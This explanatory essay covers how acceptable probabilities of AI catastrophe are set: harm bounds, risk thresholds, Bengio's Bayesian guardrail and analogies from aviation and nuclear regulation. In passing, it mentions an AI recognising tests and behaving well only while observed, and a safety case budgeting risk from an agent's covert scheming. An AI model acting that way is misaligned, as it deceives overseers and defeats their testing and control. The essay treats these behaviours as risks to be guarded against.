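# Naming an acceptable probability of AI catastrophe: numerical harm bounds and the risk limits they require

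## What does it mean to put a number on acceptable risk?

Acceptable risk is the amount of danger people will tolerate for the benefits of an activity. Some regulators express it as a number. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite that figure in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, where they ask whether developers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems should work to similar limits. The harms that worry people most from these systems are catastrophes, meaning mass death or worse, though the cut-off varies. Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026,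 *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

Mathematical proof once seemed to make such numbers unnecessary. In the 2000s and early 2010s, researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, hoped to use it to build an AI that would stay safe even while rewriting its own code. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI explained that if each rewrite carries an independent chance of disaster, the total risk accumulates, whereas the steps of a valid proof add no such risk. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) warned that the formal definition of good behaviour might leave something out and that the proof might contain a mistake. Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) still called proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling advanced AI. *Towards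 Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, accepts either a proof or a weaker guarantee, an upper bound on the probability of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) attempts to calculate such bounds. If a bound is above zero, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Probability and severity

In safety work, risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, defines it this way, and the European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), uses nearly the same wording. Some standards for managers define risk more broadly, so that the chance of a good outcome also counts as a risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and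 colleagues (2026) prefer the narrower definition where lives are at stake. Benefits matter later, when someone decides how much risk is worth taking.

The definition of risk includes both the probability of harm and its severity. A footbridge over a stream and a motorway bridge at rush hour might have the same chance of collapsing this year, but the motorway bridge poses the greater risk because its collapse would likely harm more people.

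The usual shortcut is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size, which gives the expected harm. For attacks that AI helps people carry out, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, each success causes $1 million of harm, and AI raises the success rate from 1% to 2%. The AI then adds $10 million a year of expected harm.

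Multiplying probability by deaths loses information. A 1 in 1,000 chance of one death and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a thousand deaths both come to 0.001 expected deaths, but many regulators treat them differently. They set one limit on individual risk (the chance that a given person dies) and another on societal risk (the chance that a single event kills many people). They may draw the societal limit as a line on a graph, called an F-N curve.

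### One bridge, four numbers

Suppose a town has built a road bridge and must decide whether to open it. A thousand bridges of the same design have each stood for a year elsewhere, and none has fallen. The town's engineer considers that record, what she knows about the steel and how older designs have fared, and puts the chance of collapse at about 1 in 5,000 a year. This is a **risk estimate**. It is her best judgement, and it doesn't guarantee that the true chance is no higher.

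The council may want a stronger assurance than an estimate. So the engineer works out the highest chance of collapse that is still plausible given the clean record. If the true chance were 3 in 1,000 a year, a thousand bridges would get through a year without a collapse only about one time in twenty. She can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below 3 in 1,000. This figure is a **harm bound**, a calculated upper limit on the probability of a specified harm. It is fifteen times her estimate because it has to allow for the possibility that the clean record was partly luck.

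A bound still depends on assumptions, here that the new bridge and its traffic will be like the others. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has completed a million test miles without incident. If human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around such cars, those miles are no longer good evidence of safety. Partly for this reason, they prefer to derive a bound from an explicit mathematical model of the world rather than from a track record alone, though the model can also be wrong.

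To decide whether the bridge should open, the council also needs a **risk threshold**, the level of risk above which the bridge may not open as it stands. Suppose it picks 1 in 1,000 a year. The estimate is well below this limit, but the bound is three times the limit. Neither figure is mistaken, so the council's rule should specify which one counts. If the bound counts, the engineer can wait until she has about 3,000 clean bridge-years or look for better evidence, such as load tests. Or the council can keep lorries off the bridge and ask her to recalculate. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies in other industries do much the same. They compare the estimated risk with the threshold, add safety measures if it is too high, and repeat.

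The estimate and the bound are claims about steel and traffic, but the threshold is a value judgement, so the council could not have arrived at 1 in 1,000 just by inspecting the bolts.

The **risk tolerance** is the risk the town actually accepts, whether or not anyone has written it down. If cracks raise the chance of collapse to 1 in 100 a year, and the council knows this but keeps the bridge open because the detour takes an hour, its tolerance is at least 1 in 100 a year, whatever limit is in the rule book. Similarly, Koessler and colleagues point out that a company that decides to release an AI model necessarily accepts some level of risk, even if it has never named one.

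Writers use these terms inconsistently. The American standards agency NIST uses "risk tolerances" where others use "thresholds", and in 2023 OpenAI used "risk thresholds" to mean limits on what its models could do, which are different from limits on risk.

### Per flight-hour, per year, per century

We can judge a risk of "one in a thousand" only if we know what period or activity it covers. A bridge with a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapse would be very dangerous if that were the chance per crossing, but very safe if it were the chance per century.

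To move between units, start from the chance that nothing goes wrong. If the bridge has a probability *p* of collapsing in any one year, it gets through a single year with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* years in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that it falls at some point in those *n* years is whatever is left over:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. For small risks, multiplication gives nearly the same result (50 × 0.1% = 5%).

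Real bridges have covered a wide range. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures on which about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, against a later failure rate of less than 0.4% per decade. Here are both, in other units and next to two round numbers:

| Chance per year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 35 (bridges of the 1870s) | 25% | 76% | 94% |
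| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 2,500 (later bridges, at most) | 0.4% | 2% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.01% |

The conversion assumes that the risk is the same each year and doesn't depend on what happened in earlier years. Often neither is quite true. Bridges rust, so the risk can rise with age. And if the engineer's 1 in 1,000 expresses doubt about whether the design is sound, surviving the first few winters removes much of that doubt, and multiplying by fifty would exaggerate the danger.

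The number of systems matters as much as the number of years. A failure rate of one in a billion per flight-hour sounds negligible, but a fleet that flies 30 million hours a year would have about a 3% chance of such a failure each year. The risk from AI can multiply much further, because a single system may act an enormous number of times. If a system handled a billion requests a day, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to some disaster, we should expect about one disaster a day. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the world model behind a safety guarantee has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan of *n* steps that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and a million steps, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to about 37%. Yudkowsky hoped proofs would avoid this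 accumulation of risk.

A threshold therefore has to specify a period, and a shorter period calls for a stricter number. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies because it matches the business year, but note that building a biological weapon can take several years, so a one-year window could miss the harm that people fear. A threshold also has to specify which harms and places it covers. American space regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). They then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is close to the previous total of 90. American nuclear rules consider people within 1 mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for societal risk, but an AI-assisted cyberattack could hit a target anywhere.

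Cyberattacks happened before AI, so a threshold may refer to marginal risk, the risk that one AI system adds to what would exist without it. Koessler and colleagues want this increase stated in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Choosing the baseline is harder. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use quite different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. If the baseline is a competitor's model, a new system's marginal risk can be close to zero even when the total risk is already large and still growing.

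### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

Most existing AI thresholds are not risk thresholds. As of September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) described them as largely qualitative or "capability-based". The three kinds in use differ in what someone has to measure.

A *risk threshold* for AI would directly limit the probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues sketch one under which a system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals use it to cause a given amount of economic damage. They leave both amounts blank.

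A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which extra safeguards become mandatory. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has one for hacking, which a model can reach by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". The threshold does not include a probability, so OpenAI tests what the model can do and does not have to estimate how many people will try to misuse it.

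A *compute threshold* is based only on how much calculation went into training a model. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (roughly, basic arithmetic steps) as posing systemic risk, and gives their providers extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

The town could write all three kinds of rule for its bridges, requiring an engineer's review for any bridge over 100 metres long, extra monitoring for any able to carry 40-tonne lorries, and a collapse probability below 1 in 1,000 a year. Length is easy to measure but reveals little about danger. The town cares about the probability of collapse, which is by far the hardest of the three to establish.

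Equally capable models can pose different risks depending on how they are released. Anterola and colleagues account for this by multiplying their expected harm by a factor that is 1 for a model open to the public through an online interface, less than 1 for a model with restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download, copy and strip of safeguards. For now, Koessler and colleagues still recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, and use risk thresholds to help decide where to set the capability thresholds.

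### The judgement inside the word "safe"

Engineers long ago stopped defining a safe bridge as one that will not fall. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", and ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". ISO/IEC also advise against using "safe" as a descriptive adjective where it adds nothing, preferring "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", for example, because the public tends to take the word as a promise of no risk.

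Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) applies this definition to AI, describing safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. On this definition, a bridge with a harm bound of 1 in 2,000 a year is safe in a town whose threshold is 1 in 1,000, but an identical bridge is unsafe in a town whose threshold is 1 in 10,000. Habli adds that anyone who calls a risk acceptable must say to whom it is acceptable and given what other considerations, which a number alone can obscure. Experts at the AI Action Summit warned that expressing a threshold as a probability can conceal how much of it is value judgement, according to the OECD's summary of their discussions, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

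Habli goes further and argues that risk itself, not only its acceptability, is a social construct rather than an objective truth. The argument has some merit, because the engineer chose which older bridges to count as similar, and another engineer might have chosen differently. But her estimate of 1 in 5,000 could still be wrong. If ten of the next thousand bridges fell down within a year, she would have to withdraw it. The same collapses might persuade the council to change its threshold of 1 in 1,000, but they could not show that the threshold had been a false statement about bridges.

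## Why does a harm bound require a choice that a proof seems to avoid?

A proof that a bridge cannot fall would satisfy any threshold the council might choose, even zero, while a harm bound above zero meets some thresholds and fails others. The proof's advantage is smaller than it looks, because a proof of safety is itself a harm bound of zero and depends on the same kinds of assumptions as any other bound.

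### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. The *safety specification* formally defines which outcomes are unacceptable. The *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model.

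One of their examples is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Most laboratories order DNA for useful research, but someone could order a sequence that helps make a pathogen. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease, and the specification requires the system to refuse dangerous sequences and accept beneficial ones. For each order, the system must verify that the risk of harmful use stays below "a conservatively specified bound". The example gives no figure for this bound, and a biosecurity officer and a vaccine researcher would probably suggest different ones.

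The definition of a guaranteed safe system does address where such figures should come from. The specification "encodes societal risk criteria, which should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". In 2024 ARIA, a British government research agency, invited proposals for tools to help people "collectively deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risk thresholds". In the formal version of the definition, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a world model and a policy (the rule the system uses to choose its actions). The verifier calculates or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in "some permissible set". The definition does not fix that set, which could be everything below one in a billion or everything below one half.

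Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10. Levels 1 to 5 cover testing, from ad hoc trials to automated tools that search for inputs on which the system fails. At Levels 6 and 7, the search would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains unchecked after a finite time. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to check. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need Level 8 or above.

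A formal proof of safety belongs at Level 9, as the special case in which "the probability of failure is 0 (relative to the world model)". A proof therefore makes the same kind of claim as a harm bound, but with a different probability.

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, draw a similar contrast for robots and self-driving cars between "provable deterministic safety", in which no scenario leads to a failure, and "provable probabilistic safety", in which the overall failure rate is provably below a threshold, θ. They favour the probabilistic kind because, as far as they know, nobody can establish that a self-driving car will never crash in real traffic. They also suggest that calculating the provable risk can help developers select a θ that is "feasible and acceptable", but a feasible threshold isn't necessarily acceptable.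 A developer might prove a crash rate below 1 in 1,000 trips, and passengers may still find that rate unacceptable. The limit that He and colleagues quote for self-driving cars comes from a survey in which half of the respondents found it acceptable.

### The most cautious plausible theory

How would anyone calculate a harm bound for an AI system acting in a world that nobody fully understands? The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, describes one approach. Tests before release are only spot checks, he argues, and a system might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. He and six colleagues therefore wanted a guardrail that would check each action just before the system takes it. They set out the mathematics in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*

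The guardrail starts with a collection of theories about how the world works. Each theory assigns probabilities to what the system will observe and to whether a given action will cause harm. Each also has an initial weight, its prior probability. As observations come in, Bayes' rule raises the weight of theories that predicted them well and lowers the weight of the others.

The paper compares these theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right about the world, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the result may be too low when the member who is right expects a disaster. To be sure it doesn't underestimate the danger, the committee has to adopt the highest estimate that any member gives. But some members may be cranks, so it first excludes anyone whose theory the evidence has made implausible. The harm bound is the estimate from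 the most cautious plausible theory.

Here is an invented example with three theories and one proposed action:

| Theory | Weight after the evidence | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 70% | 0.1% |
| Middling | 25% | 1% |
| Pessimistic | 5% | 40% |

The weighted average of the three estimates is about 2.3%. To get a bound instead, the guardrail needs a rule for which theories count as plausible. One of the paper's rules uses a number α between 0 and 1. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and those ranked above it. If α is 0.1, the pessimistic theory is excluded, because its 5% weight is less than a tenth of the combined 100%, and the bound is 1%. If α is 0.01, the pessimistic theory stays and the bound is 40%.

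Finally, the guardrail compares the bound with a threshold and rejects the action if the bound is higher. With a threshold of 5%, the action goes ahead when α is 0.1 but not when α is 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5%, the guardrail rejects it for both values of α.

In the main theorem, the user first chooses δ, the acceptable chance that the bound ever fails. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the plausible set at every step and the true chance of harm never exceeds the bound.

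The theorem requires the true theory to be in the collection from the start. According to *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about the paper, the theorem guarantees nothing if the true theory is missing, and checking that it is there amounts to the same problem the guarantee was meant to solve. This is a serious difficulty for a system that acts in the open world. Even if someone overcame it, the user would still have to choose the threshold. The threshold is not part of the theorem, which holds equally well whether the user rejects every action with a 1% bound or accepts them all. δ is also a tolerance, but for a wrong bound rather than for harm itself.

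### The exploding bandit

The researchers tested the guardrail in a small game where a simple AI agent plays a row of ten slot machines (a "bandit"). Each machine's average payout depends on ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see and a hidden pattern that it has to infer from the payouts. Each of the 1,024 possible patterns corresponds to a theory. The agent has up to 25 turns and tends to choose machines that it expects to pay well, but if a payout exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the game ends. The researchers included this conflict to imitate cases where what a user wants, such as profit, is at odds with safety.

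The researchers compared several guardrails at different thresholds over 10,000 games. One guardrail cheated, since it had access to the hidden pattern and hence the exact probability of an explosion on each turn. Its player almost never died when the threshold was low enough, but died often when the threshold was 0.1. As the researchers point out, a 10% risk on each of 25 turns adds up to a 93% chance of death. The guardrail had the correct probabilities, but the threshold allowed those risks. To keep the risk over a whole game below 1%, the threshold would have to be about 0.04% per turn.

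The same trade-off applied to the guardrails without inside knowledge. One that averaged over the theories prevented all deaths at low thresholds but allowed many at higher ones. Another used the most cautious plausible theory, and its results depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, even at higher thresholds, so its player rarely died but won little. It rejected very little when α was near 1, and deaths were frequent. The extra risk increased winnings up to a point, but at a threshold of 0.1 the player started to die so early that its winnings fell.

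With 1,024 equally likely patterns, a bound guaranteed to hold with 95% confidence needs an α below about 1 in 20,000, and at values that close to zero the guardrail blocked nearly every move. At larger values of α, the bound held more often than the theorem guarantees, but a large α usually led to an underestimate for the most dangerous moves.

Two people could accept all of these results and still choose different thresholds, because one cares more about the winnings.

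Bengio's later work separates the threshold from the results more explicitly. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose an AI that only makes predictions and has no goals of its own. A guardrail withholds any prediction whose release would raise the chance of harm too much. They use one threshold for each answer and another for the system's whole deployment, which they describe as "normatively specified". People also have to decide what counts as harm. The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a "dangerous" predictor, meaning one whose added risk over the whole deployment exceeds the threshold. If someone raises the threshold, fewer of the same predictors count as dangerous.

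Even choosing the threshold's unit requires judgement. Bengio and colleagues measure added risk by the change in the log-odds of harm, compared with a system that never answers. (The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) Suppose the limit allows the odds to double. If the chance of harm without the system is 1 in a million, the system may raise it to about 2 in a million, but if the chance is already 10%, the system may raise it to about 18%. Koessler and colleagues prefer absolute increases, which would rule out a limit of this kind.

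The mathematics does little to restrict the choice of an acceptable probability. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines an AI agent as safe if its chance of making a dangerous request at any given step, having made none so far, is at most λ. The definition allows λ to be any real number, including 1, which would make every agent safe.

### Dividing one limit among a trillion actions

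The guardrail applies its threshold to single actions, but the public presumably cares about the total risk, which can approach certainty even when every action passes. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can repeat an action that carries a small chance of disaster and otherwise returns it to where it started. Each repetition passes a strict test, but an agent that keeps repeating the action will eventually meet disaster.

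Suppose that a society decides to accept at most a 1 in 100 million chance per year that AI causes a catastrophe, and that AI systems take a trillion actions a year. The simplest way to divide the limit is to add up the risks. The chance that at least one action causes a catastrophe is never more than the sum of the chances for each. So the society can meet its limit by allowing each action

10⁻⁸ ÷ 10¹² = 10⁻²⁰

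or 1 in 100 billion billion. A limit of one in a billion per action may sound strict, but it is 100 billion times looser:

| Limit per action | Catastrophes to expect from a trillion actions a year, at the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | 1,000 |
| 1 in a trillion (10⁻¹²) | 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in 1,000 years |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1 in 100 million years |

Nobody could confirm 10⁻²⁰ from a clean record alone, which at a trillion actions a year would take about 300 million years to collect.

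Adding up the risks of individual actions is always safe but can be far too strict, because it assumes the worst case, in which those risks never overlap. Suppose the only danger is a single hidden flaw that has a 1 in 100 million chance of existing and, if it exists, will make the system cause a catastrophe whatever it is asked to do. Then every action carries a risk of 1 in 100 million, and so does the whole year. Limiting each action to 10⁻²⁰ would forbid this system even though it meets the society's limit exactly. Real systems probably fall between these two cases, since copies of one model share many of their flaws but meet different situations.

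The society also doesn't have to treat all actions alike. Most of what AI systems do, such as correcting spelling, could not realistically cause mass death. If only one action in a million could, and the others carry no risk, the society can divide the whole limit among a million risky actions, allowing each a risk of 10⁻¹⁴. But someone then has to sort the actions correctly, and mistakes in sorting are another source of risk.

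The limit must also cover the chance that the bound is wrong. For the Bayesian guardrail, the theorem cannot guarantee a total risk below δ plus the sum of the risks allowed for each action. With δ at 5%, no threshold per action can guarantee a total below 1 in 100 million, so the society would need a δ of less than 1 in 100 million. Even in the slot-machine game, with its 1,024 theories, that requires an α of less than about 1 in 100 billion.

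Now suppose that ten developers share the limit equally. Each may impose a risk of 1 in a billion per year, and if each one's systems take a trillion actions, the limit per action falls to 10⁻²¹. If each developer instead adopts the society's entire limit as its own, all ten can comply while the total risk reaches 1 in 10 million, ten times what the society agreed to.

Divisions other than equal shares can also look fair. A developer with half the users might ask for half the allowance, arguing that it provides half the benefits. A small developer could reply that this rewards whoever grew fastest. If an eleventh developer arrives, the other ten have to give up some of their allowance, the newcomer has to stay out, or the total has to rise. Probability theory can't settle these disputes, because it requires only that the shares add up to no more than the limit.

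In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) divide a risk limit among different sources of harm. They drafted a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write some of the code for its robots, which work alongside people. The case sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that the agent causes unacceptable harm over three months, meaning a death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million. It assigns half of this, 1 in 20,000, to harm that involves human malice and half to harm that doesn't. It then splits the second half equally between the agent's mistakes and its scheming (covertly pursuing aims that the company doesn't share), at 1 in 40,000 each.

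Scheming could do harm through the robots' code or through the agent's direct actions on the company's own systems. Barrett and colleagues haven't yet divided the allowance between these routes in their draft. They provisionally give the whole 1 in 40,000 to the robots' code, which leaves nothing for the agent's direct actions. They also list "No derivation of the numeric target" among the draft's weaknesses. The equal splits are easy to check, but the 1 in 10,000 they start from has no stated basis. If a thousand companies each ran an agent exactly at that limit, we should expect such harm about once every two and a half years.

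### Does a proof avoid the choice?

A verifier can prove a zero probability of harm only relative to a world model and a specification, and either can leave something out. The proof therefore doesn't make all this arithmetic unnecessary, even though zero divided among ten developers and a trillion actions is still zero.

Cryptographers have worked with such proofs for longer, and MIRI collected some cases where the proofs fell short. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system would require factoring a very large number, which mathematicians assumed but had not proved to be hard. Soon afterwards Ron Rivest pointed out that an attacker who could trick the user into decrypting a chosen message could break the system much more easily. Rabin's proof was correct, but his formal definition of security did not cover that trick. In 2007 another group published a digital signature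 scheme with a four-page proof of its security. Two years later other researchers broke the scheme, and the proof turned out to contain an error.

Computers can now catch most errors of the second kind. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people can inspect the checker even when they can't follow the proof. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay on gwern.net, treats the unreliability of proofs as a cap on how confident anyone can be in any belief. Machine checking raises that cap a good deal.

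A proof does not fix an incomplete specification. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 conference participants, separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). A proof is a form of verification. The forum post *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* objects that, to prove that a program threatens nothing else in the world, someone would first have to write down all the ways in which actions can harm the world.

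Suppose officials have a flawless proof and are 99.9% confident that its model and specification omit nothing important. If something is missing, they think the chance of a catastrophe that year is 1 in 100. The risk is then about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times the limit of 1 in 100 million. They should compare that figure with the limit rather than the verifier's zero, which is correct but leaves out the chance that something is missing.

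A proof that holds in every possible world is unaffected by errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues place such proofs at the top of their scale for world models. A proof that a translated computer program always gives the same outputs as the original could be one. For a narrow task like that, the remaining risk may be too small to require arguing about a threshold. But without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs. A proof about catastrophe needs a world model because whether an output kills anyone depends on what happens next.

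Often the proof also contains a threshold. Dalrymple and colleagues give as a sample specification that an AI "never takes any actions that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed". To formalize this, someone has to decide how probable a harm must be to count as plausible. If any probability above zero counts, the specification forbids a self-driving car from making any journey, because a realistic world model gives every journey some chance of an accident. So someone has to choose a permitted risk, perhaps one in a billion per journey, before the verifier can prove that the car stays below it.

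### Accepting a risk without naming it

Even with a proof, someone has to decide whether to switch the system on. Some risk remains outside the proof, and it will never be exactly zero, so anyone who insisted on zero risk would never switch the system on. Switching it on therefore implies a risk tolerance, as Koessler and colleagues observed of any decision to release a model.

The argument is weaker for people who don't know that any risk remains. A driver who doesn't know his brakes are worn hasn't accepted the danger, though he may have been careless about checking. A developer who sincerely believed that a proof removed all risk would be in a similar position. But few people who work with such proofs can believe this. Even MIRI told its readers in 2013 that "there aren't any zero-risk solutions". A developer who knows this and goes ahead is accepting the remaining risk, even without putting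 a figure on it.

An implied tolerance may be better or worse than a declared one, even when the risk is the same. Suppose two towns each have a bridge with a 1 in 2,000 chance of collapse per year. The first council has voted for a limit of 1 in 1,000. The second has never discussed a limit and repairs its bridge as money allows. The residents face the same danger, but the first council has announced that it will knowingly let people cross a bridge that may kill them, provided the chance is low enough. An engineer there who could cheaply halve the risk may feel entitled to stop, because the bridge already complies. The second council has given nobody permission to stop, and it can honestly call any collapse a failure of its policy. People who object to putting a number on acceptable deaths often have this real difference in mind.

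The second town's approach has a drawback too, because residents can't object to a limit that nobody has stated. Nor can they notice that the council tolerates a risk of 1 in 2,000 on their bridge and 1 in 20,000 on the one next to the golf club. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar argument for quantitative guarantees. They write that developers in other dangerous industries have to state the assumptions behind their conclusion that a system meets society's risk thresholds, which lets regulators and the public challenge those assumptions. The second town's residents may not get that chance until the inquiry after a collapse.

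There is a case for leaving a tolerance unstated, but it concerns what announcing a limit means, and it applies no more to proofs than to harm bounds. A developer with a proof can publish its estimate of the risk that the proof leaves out and the most risk it would accept, or it can publish the proof alone and let people assume that the risk is zero.

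## How have other dangerous industries set their limits?

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants have used numerical risk limits for decades, and their documents record where many of the numbers came from. Some regulators compared the danger with risks that people already run, some copied another regulator, and some weighed the cost of safety measures against the lives they would save. The limits differ in both size and legal force. A Dutch council cannot legally allow new homes where the risk exceeds one of these limits, while America's best-known nuclear limits are not binding on power companies.

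### Aviation: one in a billion

American law requires any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", and no single fault may cause one. The law gives no figure, but the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), puts the limit on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour or less. It defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Milder failures have looser limits, such as one in 10 million where a few people could suffer serious or fatal injuries.

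British regulators worked out the figure in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They believed that severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours and roughly estimated that 10% came from faults in an aircraft's systems. System faults should therefore cause less than one accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every possible fault to check this total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

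10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

The regulators took the existing accident rate as tolerable and tried to stop new systems from making it worse. None of their inputs was a measure of how much danger passengers would accept. The figure of 100 failure conditions per aircraft was a guess, and an aircraft with 300 could pass every check with three times the intended total risk.

The FAA adopted these limits in 1982, the European authorities used the same values, and the 2024 guidance leaves them unchanged. European regulators also plan to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis over crowded areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, though air taxis are very different from Concorde.

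The FAA warns that the values are not accident-rate goals. It won't accept a calculation of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen, and it doesn't think it feasible to assign probabilities to pilots' errors. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, showed why this matters. In each case a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would react quickly. The type had been in service for less than two years and had flown far fewer than a billion hours. Congress responded with a law in 2020, and the FAA's guidance now emphasises that manufacturers should document how long pilots take to respond. The FAA still judges the overall record acceptable, but it credits fail-safe design as well as the numerical values.

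### American nuclear power: a thousandth of other risks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, began work on numerical safety goals after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and settled on them in 1986. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes the arguments made during that period.

The final policy has two numerical objectives. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles (50 in an earlier version), the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. At 1980s death rates, these limits were about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million per year.

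The commissioners set the limit at 0.1% of background risk because they thought this low enough that people living near a plant "would have no special concern". They added that a risk above that level would not necessarily be significant. The percentage is therefore a judgement about when neighbours have reason to worry. Because the limit is tied to background risk, the objective, read literally, would allow reactors to pose a greater risk if more Americans died in car crashes.

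Rival proposals differed widely. An industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, suggested an individual risk limit of 1 in 100,000 per year, about 20 times looser than the NRC's eventual figure for prompt deaths. The NRC's own advisory committee based its proposal on coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same electricity. Two engineers at General Atomics offered a choice of limits for accidents with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Such an accident could cause up to 100 eventual cancer deaths under a "balanced risk policy", but only 0.1 under an "emphasized risk policy".

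Neither of the NRC's health objectives limits how many people may die at once. The advisory committee pointed out that even the cancer objective concerns individual risk, because it doesn't depend on how many people live near a plant.

The NRC also uses targets for the reactor itself, which are easier to check than limits on deaths. The probability of severe core damage should be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The Atomic Industrial Forum had defended this figure by arguing that an accident like Three Mile Island should happen only once in several decades. With 300 reactors exactly at the limit, we would expect one such accident about every 33 years on average.

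The second target, for a large release of radioactive material, was 1 in a million per reactor-year, but nobody had defined "large". After years of work, staff concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent, and the commissioners let them stop trying to define it. For existing reactors, the staff relied instead on the core-damage target and a 1 in 10 limit on the chance that the containment building fails after core damage. Multiplying the two gives a limit of about one release per 100,000 reactor-years.

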